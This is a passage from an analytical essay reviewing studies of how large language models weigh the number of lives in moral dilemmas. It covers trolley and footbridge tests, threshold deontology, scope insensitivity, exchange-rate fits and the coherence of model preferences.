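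This is weaker evidence about number than it may seem, because the distance combines nine attributes and ignores direction. Suppose number has an effect of 0.6 in people, and two models match people on every other attribute. If one model always saves the larger group (an effect of 1.0) and the other only slightly prefers it (0.2), both are at a distance of 0.4. A smaller distance in larger models could therefore mean that they favour the larger group more strongly, that they favour it less strongly, or that they are closer to people on age or gender while their response to number is unchanged.

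### Reasons before and after the choice

A model might save the larger group because it counts lives or because some other consideration happens to favour that group. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* examined the reasons that models gave in 640 crash dilemmas with one to five people on each side. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted these reasons under sixteen labels, a scheme called MoralLens. Eight labels count as consequentialist, such as saving the most lives or saving those with the most years left to live, and eight as deontological, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable.

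Every model gave more deontological reasons when the groups were equal in size and more consequentialist reasons when they were unequal. The contrast was larger in models that scored higher on the MMLU exam. The researchers take this to mean that models adapt their ethical framework to the situation. But a model with a single fixed framework could produce the same contrast. When the groups are equal, the number of lives saved is the same either way, so even a model that gives great weight to numbers has to give some other reason for its choice.

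The labels also don't separate the two theories cleanly. The scheme classes equal treatment as deontological, but models that cited it more often also tended to save the larger group more often. That makes sense if equal treatment means giving each life the same value, because five lives then count for more than one.

Whether the models reasoned before or after deciding affected both their choices and the reasons they gave. When they reasoned first, they saved 79% of the extra lives they could have saved by choosing the larger group, compared with 64% when they decided first. Yet their reasons were more often consequentialist when they decided first (about 62%, compared with about 53% when they reasoned first). The paper's abstract describes reasoning before the choice as favouring deontological principles, but on average across the models the split between the two kinds of reason was nearly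 even.

The researchers hypothesise that a model which answers at once relies more on associations with the kinds of people involved, then justifies its choice by outcomes. This is possible because the groups in their dilemmas can differ in both size and membership, for instance five criminals against one doctor. For the same reason, the 79% and 64% do not measure how much weight models give to number alone. The reasons that models gave before choosing also predicted their choices better than those they gave afterwards, but this is a correlation across models and doesn't prove that the written reasoning produced the choice.

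Training has an influence too. The study compared six reasoning models with similar ordinary models that it had prompted to reason first, and on average the reasoning models saved more of the extra lives:

| Ordinary model | Share of extra lives saved | Reasoning counterpart | Share of extra lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 0.99 |
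| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.77 | QwQ 32B | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.94 | DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 |

The first row helps interpret the negative effects in the earlier comparison. Llama 3.1 8B spared the larger group only about 35% of the time when bin Ahmad and Takemoto tested it, but here it saved somewhat more than half of the extra lives. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the scenarios and scoring differ. Still, a settled preference for saving fewer people should have persisted when the prompt changed.

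The researchers also compared four models before and after direct preference optimisation, a stage of training in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. Each model saved more of the extra lives afterwards. In Tülu 3 70B, for example, the share rose from 0.80 to 0.88. The preference for larger groups may therefore come partly from these judgements of which answer is better, as well as from the text the models first learned from.

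### Someone dies either way

The Moral Machine measures how much weight a respondent gives to the number of lives at stake, but only over a narrow range. The widest gap is one life against five, so the results cannot show whether a model would treat a hundred lives differently from ten thousand.

The car also kills somebody whatever the respondent chooses. As in Foot's case of the tram driver, a general rule against killing can't decide between the options, because it counts against both. A consequentialist and a strict deontologist could therefore both save the larger group every time, and each would have an effect of 1.

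The experiment can test one narrower rule, against steering the car into people. An agent that never swerved would have an effect of 1 for staying on course and an effect of 0 for number, because the larger group is in the car's path half the time. GPT-4 clearly does not follow this rule. It spared the larger group in over 95% of crashes. Sparing that group required swerving in about half of all crashes, so GPT-4 must have swerved in at least 90% of those. But swerving is like throwing the switch in Thomson's bystander case, and none of the crashes resembles the footbridge case. And if a model refused to swerve at one against five, we could not tell from the experiment whether it would swerve to save a thousand.

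## The case that models keep moral rules until enough lives are at stake

In the footbridge case, unlike a Moral Machine crash, the agent can avoid killing anyone, so a rule against killing can decide the case. There is good evidence that models refuse to break this rule when a few lives are at stake. Researchers have also found that several moral rules weaken as the stakes rise, but they have hardly tested how many lives it takes to override the rule against killing.

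### The lever and the footbridge

*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* tested each model on both trolley cases, with five lives against one. The researchers let the model analyse the case first and pressed it for a decision if it hadn't made one. They recorded a refusal to choose only if the model still declined.

| Model | Pulls the lever? | Pushes the man? | Reason given on the footbridge |
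|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes | No | Direct intentional killing |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | No | Do not actively kill |
| Perplexity Sonar | Yes | No | Intentional killing |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | No | Uses a person as an instrument |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Yes | No | Direct killing is impermissible |
| Grok 4 | Yes | No | Equivalent to murder |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | Yes | Same numerical outcome |
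| Mistral Medium 3.1 | Declined | Declined | Declined a personal decision |

Seven models pulled the lever and one declined to choose. On the footbridge, six refused to push, one declined to choose, and Gemini pushed. The number of lives at stake was the same in both cases, so the six models that changed their answer were responding to the difference in the act. The study records one choice per model and leaves repeated questioning to future work, so it doesn't show how firmly each model holds its position.

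Newer models behave in much the same way. In *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark of moral dilemmas, all ten models pulled the lever in over 90% of runs. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), every model broke the rule in nearly all its answers to the trolley case and kept it in nearly all its answers to a case about a doctor. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged it impermissible to push the stranger because he would become a mere means to an end, but the five models in that comparison did not all agree.

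Models will pull the lever for a net gain of one life. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models 27 dilemmas from a website of absurd trolley problems, where millions of visitors had already voted. It posed each dilemma under ten ethical framings, such as utilitarianism and family loyalty, for 3,780 decisions in total. In its table of choices, every model diverts the trolley from five people towards one, and also from five towards four. Among the website's visitors, 73% pulled the lever in the first case and 68% in the second. The study changed the number of people on the side track only once, from one to four, and kept the number saved at five.

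An agent that kills four people with the lever to save five treats a death it causes that way as at most 1.25 times as bad as a death it allows. If the same agent won't push one man to save five, it either treats a death by pushing as at least five times as bad as a death it allows or is following a rule. The two studies tested mostly different versions of the models, so nobody has shown that one model gave all of these answers. But a rule against pushing that doesn't cover the lever is a simple explanation for the combination, and the reasons the models gave draw the same distinction.

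Models also object to sacrificing people when asked about it in general terms. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 older models on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire that psychologists use with people. One part measures support for harming some people for a greater good. It includes the statement that innocent people must sometimes die as collateral damage if more are saved overall. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), ordinary people average 3.31 on this part. Eleven of the models answered consistently enough to score, and nine of these were significantly below the human average, including GPT-4 at 2.04 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 1.53. But the statement about collateral damage doesn't specify how many people would be saved, so a low score could reflect either an absolute rule against such harm or a very high threshold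 for allowing it.

The refusal to push is less stable than these results suggest. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated an earlier comparison of OpenAI's models with several versions of each prompt. In the lever dilemma, all four models gave almost uniformly utilitarian answers to questions reworded to avoid framing effects and memorised text. In the footbridge dilemma, OpenAI's reasoning models chose to push in 43% and 71% of answers to some versions, but mostly refused to answer or chose not to push in others. If a model breaks the rule only once enough lives are at stake, rewording the dilemma should not change its verdict while the act and the number of people on the track stay the same.

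### Rules under higher stakes

In the Heinz dilemma, a man steals a drug he can't afford to save his dying wife. All eight models in the first study approved of the theft when pressed, so one life was enough to override the rule against stealing. For six of them, five lives were not enough to override the rule against killing. Alexander's sliding version of the threshold predicts this difference, since it takes less to justify a lesser wrong. The result is partly due to the story, in which the druggist charges an exploitative price and the husband has tried everything else. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, models were more divided about Heinz than about the trolley problem.

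A better test keeps the rule the same and raises the stakes. Wu, Ren and colleagues did this in *Resource-rational moral judgment* (2024), with 200 people and three models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral 8x7B. They hypothesized that people follow a simple rule when little is at stake, because rules save effort, and work through the consequences when a better decision is worth the extra effort.

In one of the two scenarios, a doctor has ten patients in a queue. The usual rule is first come, first served, but the first patient never has the most severe symptoms. Symptoms range from low to medium severity in the low-stakes version and from medium to high in the high-stakes version, but the gap in severity between the first patient and the sickest one stays the same. Each person saw only one version, and each model answered each question 50 times. The table gives average ratings of how acceptable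 each action is, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Respondent | Treat the first in line: low stakes | High stakes | Treat someone else first: low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.0 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 6.3 |

People preferred to keep the rule at low stakes and break it at high stakes. GPT-4 moved in the same direction. Its rating for treating someone else first rose by 1.4 points and crossed the middle of the scale, which suggests that it doesn't treat the rule as absolute. Mixtral favoured the sicker patient at both levels. GPT-3.5 showed no significant change, but at most a third of its answers contained usable ratings.

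Although GPT-4's ratings shifted at high stakes, it still named the first patient every time the researchers asked whom the doctor should treat first. A threshold above the stakes tested would explain the unchanged choice but not the shift in ratings, because higher severity should make no difference below a threshold. The shift looks more like GPT-4 weighed the rule against the benefit and still favored the rule.

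In the second scenario, a stranger offers a man money to paint ten of his neighbours' front doors blue. The offer is $50,000 at low stakes and $5 million at high stakes. With the higher offer, people's rating for accepting rose from 4.4 to 5.3, Mixtral's from 3.5 to 5.1 and GPT-4's from 3.3 to 3.8. GPT-4 gave refusal the maximum rating of 7.0 at both levels, so it still favoured following the rule when the offer was a hundred times larger. Each scenario compared only two levels of stakes, so the results can show that higher stakes weaken a model's adherence to a rule, but not the level at which the model abandons it.

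A later study, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026), covers many more rules and models. It used 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a rule such as "do not kill" or "do not break the law". In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers rewrote the dilemmas in up to three ways. One version spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, for instance by adding that it would "prevent greater loss of life". Another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with family or friends. They gave the original and rewritten dilemmas to 22 models and collected 60 answers per dilemma.

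In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models mostly kept the rule. Nearly all became more likely to break it in the rewritten versions, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Spelling out the consequences had the largest average effect across the models. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, spelling out the consequences made people 8.3 points more likely to break the rule, but they responded more to suffering (10.5 points) and personal relationships (12.2 points).

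These results fit the idea that models keep rules by default and relax them when they attend to the consequences. However, the rewritten versions were meant to make the outcomes more prominent without changing them. Sauter and Schirmer changed the emphasis once and didn't vary the number of lives at stake. The averages also can't show whether there is a threshold. A rise of 10 points across the 269 dilemmas with added consequences could mean that a model became slightly more willing to break the rule in all of them, as a free trade-off would predict. It could also mean that the model's choice reversed completely in about 27 dilemmas and stayed the same in the rest, as we would expect if the new wording had pushed those few over a threshold.

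*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) comes closer to measuring a response curve because it raises the severity of a situation in several steps. In one scenario, chemical waste is spilling, and an agent can intervene at once or wait for legal review. At each step, the researchers averaged the model's verdicts over five paraphrases. As the spill got worse, every model became more likely to intervene, except those that already did so almost every time. If a model had followed an absolute rule to wait for legal review, its verdicts would not have changed with the severity of the spill.

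The rule here concerns procedure, though, and the steps don't correspond to numbers of lives. The pattern also didn't hold in all the other scenarios. In one about whether to recommend a sale, most models became less likely to recommend it as the situation escalated, but GPT-5.4 was least likely to recommend it at the fourth level and became more willing again at the fifth, which wouldn't happen if it had a single threshold.

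### Instructions to keep the rule

If models already hold moral rules with thresholds, an instruction to follow a strict rule should raise the threshold, and an instruction to weigh dignity against numbers should leave it in the middle. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025), in *Human Realignment*, tested instructions of this kind to find out whether a judge could safely take advice from a language model. They gave 41 moral dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini (a small reasoning model from OpenAI) and collected 65,575 answers.

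In one condition, the models received no moral instruction. The deontological instruction called human dignity an absolute principle and told the model to disregard how many lives it could save. The utilitarian instruction told it to save as many lives as possible. The balancing instruction described dignity as a flexible limit and said that the number of lives should count. This is close to threshold deontology, but the instruction didn't specify when the number of lives should override dignity. The table shows how often the models chose to sacrifice someone across all 41 dilemmas.

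| Instruction | GPT-4 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 76% |
| Deontological | 70% | 13% |
| Balancing | 89% | 73% |
| Utilitarian | 87% | 82% |

Engel and colleagues call GPT-4 "outright utilitarian". It pulled the lever every time in the lever case, even when instructed not to trade lives. Without any instruction, the three models together chose to intervene in 64% of answers across all the dilemmas, compared with 52% for people. GPT-3.5 declined to decide in 69% of its answers under the deontological instruction and 80% under the balancing one.

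GPT-4's answers to the footbridge dilemma don't fit this description. Without an instruction, it declined to decide in half of its answers and chose not to push in another 44%. It never pushed under the deontological instruction and pushed 80% of the time under the utilitarian one. Oddly, it pushed every time under the instruction to balance. A model that only counted lives would have pushed in all four conditions, so GPT-4 had a tendency against pushing that an instruction could strengthen or remove.

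In a third case, a surgeon can save five patients by killing a healthy one for organs. GPT-4 chose to do it almost every time under every instruction. That is hard to reconcile with its reluctance on the footbridge, since most people would think the surgeon's act at least as bad. The wording may be partly responsible. The researchers added a closing line to the dilemmas that didn't involve a trolley, and their example is "If you pull the lever, you will save five patients." If the surgeon's case ended like that, the question GPT-4 answered looked a lot like the trolley question.

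o3-mini followed the deontological instruction strictly. It never pulled the lever, pushed the man or cut up the patient. The researchers conclude that it would not balance the two concerns when told to, because the balancing instruction changed little. Another explanation is that its default answers were balanced already. Under the balancing instruction it pulled the lever in 96% of answers but operated on the healthy patient in only 24%, and with no instruction at all that second figure was 28%. An agent that gave weight to both dignity and numbers might well choose in this way. Five lives stand against one in all three of these cases. The researchers varied the instruction and never swept the number of lives, so their data can't show whether o3-mini would have operated to save fifty.

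*CORDA* found almost the opposite problem in newer models, which often ignored an instruction to minimise total harm if it required them to harm someone directly, especially in medical dilemmas. They were more flexible in dilemmas about animals and personal relationships. Sauter and Schirmer likewise found that newer releases from most developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, followed moral rules more strictly than older ones. GPT-4's utilitarian answers may therefore be a poor guide to how current models choose.

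*CORDA* offers an explanation for this strictness that would undermine the threshold reading. During safety training, models learn which outputs earn a low score, and they keep avoiding those outputs even when a user gives them different moral priorities. A model that avoids any answer in which it kills someone would refuse to push someone whether five people or five million were on the track, so its rule would in effect be absolute.

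### The missing sweep

At least in 2025 or 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment that would distinguish a model that never breaks the rule from one with a high threshold. The experiment would use a dilemma in which the agent must kill one person to save others, and would raise the number saved from a handful to thousands or millions. Without it, we don't know how many lives it would take for language models to switch in footbridge cases, if they would switch at all. The evidence for a threshold is that models refuse to kill one person to save five, and that they show signs of bending other rules. This gap is serious because nearly every threshold deontologist would also refuse at five lives.

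The closest published test is an experiment in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which tests models that accept both images and text. It varies the ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed, so saving two people by sacrificing one has the same ratio as saving four by sacrificing two. For each model, the researchers fitted a straight line to the probability of acting and used its slope to measure sensitivity to the stakes. When they described the dilemma in words, GPT-4o mini and the small Chinese model Qwen3-VL-8B had clearly positive slopes, meaning that a higher ratio made them more likely to act. When they presented it as an image, the slopes fell sharply, often almost to zero. A third model, LLaVA-v1.6-34B, had a slope close to zero in every format.

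The positive slopes are evidence against an absolute rule in those models, at least for the dilemmas in the test. But a straight-line fit can't show whether a model switches at a particular ratio. The two invented models below have the same fitted slope, 0.18 for each step in the ratio, and the same average probability of acting.

| Ratio of lives saved to lives lost | 1:1 | 2:1 | 3:1 | 4:1 | 5:1 |
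|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt change | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Steady change | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

The first switches sharply between three and four lives saved for each one lost, while the second responds to every increase in the ratio. Researchers would have to publish the probability at each ratio, as well as the slope, to tell them apart. Grouping dilemmas by ratio also hides any effect of scale. Killing one person to save a thousand has the same ratio as killing a thousand to save a million, but a threshold deontologist might accept one and reject the other.

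### Switch points in people

Researchers have varied the number of lives at stake in experiments on people, although over a short range. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) put 189 people in the driver's seat of a virtual car that was about to hit somebody. When one person stood in one lane and two, four or six stood in the other, almost everyone spared the larger group. Seven drivers hit the larger group when it had two people, 12 when it had four and 7 when it had six.

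The researchers then gave drivers a stronger reason not to save the larger group. In one series, one adult stood on the pavement and two to six stood on the road. The drivers could save the group only by mounting the pavement, where a pedestrian expects to be safe. In another series, they could save two to seven people only by driving off a cliff. The researchers fitted a simple model in which choices change at a single group size. In the best fit, the change came between two and three people for the pavement, and between four and five for the cliff.

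The higher number for self-sacrifice makes sense if drivers demand more in return for a greater loss. But these numbers are not quite switch points in the sense used for models, because most drivers mounted the pavement at every group size, even for two people, and the majority only grew larger. About half were already willing to go over the cliff for the smallest gain in lives. Some drivers told the researchers afterwards that the car was too slow to kill anyone, so they may have held back for that reason.

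The evidence is stronger for individual drivers. If each driver had a personal switch point, only 2.56% of the choices in the pavement series and 5.2% in the cliff series would be inconsistent with it. Part of this close fit comes from drivers who always saved the larger group, because they fit the pattern perfectly without ever switching. But the drivers who did switch seldom switched back as the group grew.

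Averaging can hide individual thresholds. If one driver switches at three people, another at four and a third at six, each has a sharp threshold, but the share of drivers willing to act rises gradually. Researchers who pool a language model's answers from separate conversations see only this kind of gradual curve. They could instead ask about every group size in one conversation, much like following a single driver, but the model might then keep to its earlier answers merely to be consistent.

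## The case that models notice more lives but not how many more

A model can rank 1,000 deaths as worse than 100 and still treat the two as almost equally bad. The Moral Machine mainly tests ranking, which only requires a model to identify the larger number. Weighing the deaths also requires it to respond more strongly as the gap grows.

When models rate one outcome at a time, their ratings grow very slowly with the size of the outcome. But the clearest evidence for this concerns money, and models respond much more strongly to size once they can compare outcomes. Direct evidence about lives is limited and mixed.

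### Scope neglect and psychophysical numbing

People often weigh numbers badly, which is the human form of scope insensitivity, also called scope neglect. In one survey, respondents said how much they would pay for nets that keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. Each respondent read only one figure for the number of birds. The three groups offered $80 to protect 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

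Psychophysical numbing is a related effect, in which saving a fixed number of lives seems less valuable when more lives are at risk overall. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues documented it in 1997, as Raiyan (2026) recounts in *Narrative over Numbers*. Sympathy can even shrink as the number of people in need grows. *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (Lee-Robbins and Adar, 2026) describes an experiment by Västfjäll and colleagues in which people gave most when they read about a single child, Rokia, and less when they also read about a second child, Moussa.

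Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they could plausibly have picked up the same habits.

### Ratings of money

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked nine chat models how they would feel about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12. The models answered on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy), and each amount came in a separate prompt. The researchers make no claim that the models feel anything. They fitted a curve to the strength of the ratings:

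strength of rating = β × (amount)^ρ

Here β sets the overall strength and the exponent ρ sets how quickly the rating grows with the amount. Ten times the money gets ten times the rating if ρ is 1, but only about twice the rating if ρ is 0.3, because 10^0.3 is about 2. The nine models had exponents between 0.01 and 0.37, so a tenfold increase multiplied their ratings by between 1.02 and 2.3. The standard estimate for people, which is based on their choices, is 0.88, or a factor of about 7.6.

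Two of the models, GPT-5 Nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated the amounts in two other settings. In one, they could see their earlier ratings, and in the other, they rated all the amounts in a single reply.

| Setting | Exponent | Effect of a tenfold amount on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Each amount alone | 0.16 to 0.20 | 1.4 to 1.6 times |
| Earlier ratings in view | 0.34 to 0.56 | 2.2 to 3.6 times |
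| All amounts together | 0.87 to 0.98 | 7.4 to 9.5 times |

The same models' ratings therefore went from barely changing with the amounts to changing almost in proportion to them. Marks and Vollberg suggest that a model rating one amount alone relies on what it has learned about how people describe such outcomes, whereas a model given several amounts can space its ratings to match them. A numbered list may itself encourage even spacing, but the ratings also became more proportional when models still answered one question at a time.

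*does chat gpt display scope insensitivity*, an older, informal test posted on the forum LessWrong, found a similar effect. It asked GPT-3.5 Turbo how much of its revenue a company should spend on a problem affecting a given share of its staff. The model gave the same answer for every share above 25%, but the effect disappeared when all the questions came in one chat.

The ratings also predict models' choices poorly. A model that valued money with an exponent of 0.3 would be indifferent between £1 for certain and a coin flip for £10, since half of 10^0.3 is almost exactly 1, even though the coin flip is worth £5 on average. In a second task, Marks and Vollberg had the models choose between gambles and certain amounts. Five of the nine took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it was worth more on average, and at most 10% of the time when it was worth less. If these five had chosen according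 to the exponents from their ratings, they would have turned down many of the gambles they accepted.

The result may not carry over to lives for two more reasons. First, the rating scale has a ceiling. Gemini 3 Flash rated wins of £0.20 to £2 at about three quarters of the maximum on average, so its rating for £12 could hardly be much higher. Second, an extra pound usually matters less to someone who already has plenty. This is a good reason to give large sums less than proportional weight, but it doesn't apply to lives, because each life belongs to a different person.

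### Donations, rivers and rescues

Raiyan ran a more direct test with victims of a food crisis. Sixteen models decided how much of a hypothetical $5 to donate when the number of victims was 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 100,000 or 3 million. The average gift fell from $3.29 for one victim to $2.38 for 3 million, a drop of about 14 cents for each tenfold increase. The models varied a lot. One version of Llama 3 70B cut its gifts steeply as the number of victims rose, while Granite 3.3 8B and Qwen3 235B ignored the number. In another experiment, a single victim and a group of eight received almost the same amount ($3.60 and $3.59) when the prompt told their stories in full.

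The number in this test is how many people need help, not how many the gift would save. If $5 buys the same amount of food in a small famine as in a large one, a donor has no reason to give more in the large one. Gifts that fall as the number rises therefore may not mean that models cannot rank the outcomes, which would be a worse failing than scope insensitivity. The prompt also told models to answer "as a person would", so they may have been imitating human donors. Granite had given almost the full $5 in Raiyan's first experiment, so it may have ignored the number because it had little left to add.

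Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, tested both ranking and weighing with a published survey about water quality in American river basins. Six models advised a household on whether to vote for a clean-up at various annual taxes. Alexander and Kling estimated each model's valuation as the tax at which it would vote yes half the time. The models ranked well when one clean-up did everything another did and more. They valued the better clean-up less in only one comparison, which chance could easily explain.

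The models responded much less to the size of the area. For a household earning $75,000, Claude Sonnet 5 valued a modest improvement at $1,155 a year if it covered the local watershed and $1,463 if it covered a region about 25 times as large. For two more ambitious clean-ups, its estimate was slightly lower for the region than for the local watershed, although the difference could be due to chance. Human respondents in the original survey valued the modest improvement about equally in the two areas ($316 and $300).

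Some of this flatness is reasonable, because a household has more reason to care about its own river than about distant ones. Sonnet 5 valued the same improvement in another watershed of equal size at only $462. Even at that lower value, 24 more watersheds would bring the total for the region to about $12,200, more than eight times what the model gave. But that would be 16% of the household's income, so an adviser could sensibly recommend paying much less. This budget limit does not apply when a model judges how bad a thousand deaths would be.

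In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), models drive tractors and can use extra fuel to avoid running over an animal. The amount of fuel needed varies, but each decision involves only one animal, so the results don't show whether a model would use more fuel to spare ten animals than one.

Fitted utilities for rescues are the closest evidence on how much models value additional lives. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) lists utilities for saving various numbers of people and animals. In one model's list, saving 60 humans has a utility of 2.91, saving two has a utility of 2.27, and saving one cockroach has a utility of −2.16. The ranking is sensible, but multiplying the number of humans by thirty adds only 0.64, far less than the 4.43 that separates two humans from a cockroach. In another model's list, going from one human to two adds 0.56, so some models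 may weigh numbers much more heavily than others. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* also supports this, since it found that Gemini 2.5 Flash responded strongly to the ratio of lives saved to lives lost, even when the dilemma was presented as an image.

Even a strong response to larger numbers wouldn't show that models weigh how many more lives are at stake. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. They multiplied every penalty in the game by the same factor, from 0.01 to 1,000. For a player who cares only about the penalties, this should matter no more than switching from pounds to pence. Yet the factor changed how often the models cooperated, and the change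 went in opposite directions for different models. Models can evidently react to the size of the numbers in a prompt for reasons unrelated to how much is at stake.

### What a logarithmic curve implies

On the logarithmic curve used for the exchange rates, going from one life saved to two counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, even though the first step saves one more person and the second saves 1,000 more. Each extra life adds roughly the slope divided by N, the number of lives saved, so the thousandth life counts about a thousandth as much as the first.

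The view that each additional life matters less is hard to defend. The thousandth person loses as much by dying as the first, and the order in which they are counted is arbitrary. But a model could have a good reason to answer as if the view were true. A claim that one act will save a million people is harder to believe than a claim that it will save ten. If a model discounts large claims, the number of people it expects to save will grow more slowly than the number in the prompt, even if it gives every life equal weight.

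The curve could also come from the fitting method. The Thurstonian model infers how far apart two utilities are from how reliably the respondent picks the higher one. An agent that values every life equally but misjudges numbers by some percentage would confuse 1,000 lives with 1,050 as often as 100 with 105. Its mistakes would depend only on the ratio between the numbers, so the method would produce a logarithmic curve. That curve would reflect how well the agent tells numbers apart, not how it values lives. A language model reads the digits exactly, so it is less likely to make this kind of error than a person estimating the size of a crowd. Still, its answers are noisy, and the noise may well be greatest when two numbers are proportionally close.

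Gambles with lives could separate these explanations. Suppose an agent can either take a coin flip between saving one person and saving a hundred, or save a fixed number for certain. An agent with logarithmic values would accept as few as ten saved for certain, while one that values every life equally would want about fifty, since the flip saves 50.5 on average. In the gambles with money, most models behaved more like the second agent, despite their sharply curved ratings.

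### How a flat curve inflates an exchange rate

Whatever causes it, a weak response to number has a large effect on exchange rates. Suppose a model's curves for two groups have the same slope a, and the preferred group's curve is higher by 0.5. The earlier formula for the exchange rate then reduces to

rate = e^(0.5 / a)

On a flatter curve, each extra life adds less, so it takes more lives to close the gap. The table shows the rate for four slopes and how often the model would save ten people over one person from the same group. The percentages assume every utility has a variance of 0.5.

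| Slope a | Saves ten over one, same group | Exchange rate between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 12 |
| 0.1 | 59% | 148 |

In every row, the model has the same mild preference between the groups: if asked to save one person from either, it would pick the preferred group 69% of the time. Only its response to number changes between rows, and that alone raises the rate from under two to nearly 150. Slopes this low may well occur, since on a logarithmic curve the utilities of 2.27 for two humans and 2.91 for sixty imply a slope of about 0.19.

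GPT-4o's rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life could likewise reflect a strong national bias, or a mild one in a model that hardly weighs numbers at all. With a slope of 1, the gap between the curves would be 2.3, and the model would save one Japanese person over one American in 99% of answers. With a slope of 0.2, the gap would be 0.46 and the share only 68%. Without the slopes, readers can't tell which is closer to the truth. In the Moral Machine dilemmas, GPT-4o saved the larger group in about 85% of crashes, whereas a model with a slope of 0.2 would save five people over one only about 63% of the time. GPT-4o's slope is therefore probably steeper than 0.2, at least in dilemmas of that kind.

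When the curve is flat, a small error in the slope also causes a large error in the rate. If the true slope is 0.2 and a researcher estimates it at 0.15, the rate comes out as 28 instead of 12. The same error at a slope of 1 would barely change the rate. Rates in the hundreds or thousands, like some in Arctotherium's results, therefore need a check on the slope before anyone reads them as extreme favouritism.

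A high rate from a flat curve is still a serious problem if it's accurate. A model that is equally likely to save one person from one group or twelve from another would make terrible decisions in an emergency, whether the cause is prejudice or low sensitivity to numbers. But the two causes need different remedies. Training the model to treat the groups equally would bring the rate down to one, but if its slope were 0.2, the model would still save one person over ten in about a third of its answers.

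## The case that the choices do not fit together

A model that responds weakly to higher stakes can still have consistent preferences, because the value it places on an outcome can level off without falling. The case for inconsistency rests on models valuing an outcome less as it improves. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) reports many such cases, even in capable models, and disputes the claim that models have coherent preferences. But the results were most consistent for outcomes about life and death, which matter most here.

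### Improving one option

Suppose a model prefers A to B. Let A+ be A with more of whatever makes A desirable, so that the model also prefers A+ to A. Transitivity then requires it to prefer A+ to B. If it prefers B to A+ instead, its preferences form a cycle.

Mazeika and colleagues found few cycles, but most of the outcomes in their random triples would have been far apart in value. A and A+ are close in value, so a small inconsistency can create a cycle. Ajayi and colleagues add that researchers can always fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. The harder test is whether the preferences carry over to new cases.

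The argument depends on the model having a preference between A and B. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) calls two options incommensurable when an agent prefers neither but isn't indifferent between them. Philosophers detect this with the small improvement test. An indifferent agent would prefer A+, a slightly better version of A, to B, so an agent that still has no preference between them wasn't indifferent between A and B. If a model without a preference has to pick one option each time, it might pick A over B and then B over A+. Its preferences would be incomplete rather than intransitive, though incomplete preferences would also rule out a single scale of value.

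### A hundred ladders

Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues and turned each into a ladder of seven steps, from worst to best. The original outcome is step 4, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse versions and three better ones to fill the other steps. *Incoherent Values?*, a set of slides from the Machine Intelligence Normative Theory (MINT) Lab, where two of the researchers work, shows a full ladder. Its original outcome is that a human is happy for ten minutes. At step 1 the person feels faintly content, at step 6 they are as happy as they have ever been, and at step 7 they are happier than they have ever been.

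A drop in the curve means little unless the higher step really is better. GPT-5.5 therefore checked 146 ladders, and the 100 that passed three tests were kept. When comparing pairs of steps, GPT-5.5 had to choose the higher one at least 95% of the time. It also had to put all seven shuffled steps in exactly the right order. Finally, it judged whether each move up the ladder changed only the intended property. This last test was lenient, since a ladder failed only if there was strong evidence against at least four of its six moves. Just nine ladders got a clear pass on all six, so some drops may come from steps that changed something else as well.

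The models then chose between each step and each of 30 fixed comparison statements, such as one alligator being saved from death. They answered each question twenty times, ten with each outcome listed first. The share of answers that favour the ladder outcome is its win rate, and the seven win rates against one comparison statement form a curve. With 100 ladders and 30 statements, each model produced 3,000 curves from about 420,000 answers. The researchers tested 16 configurations, counting a model with reasoning on and the same model with reasoning off as two.

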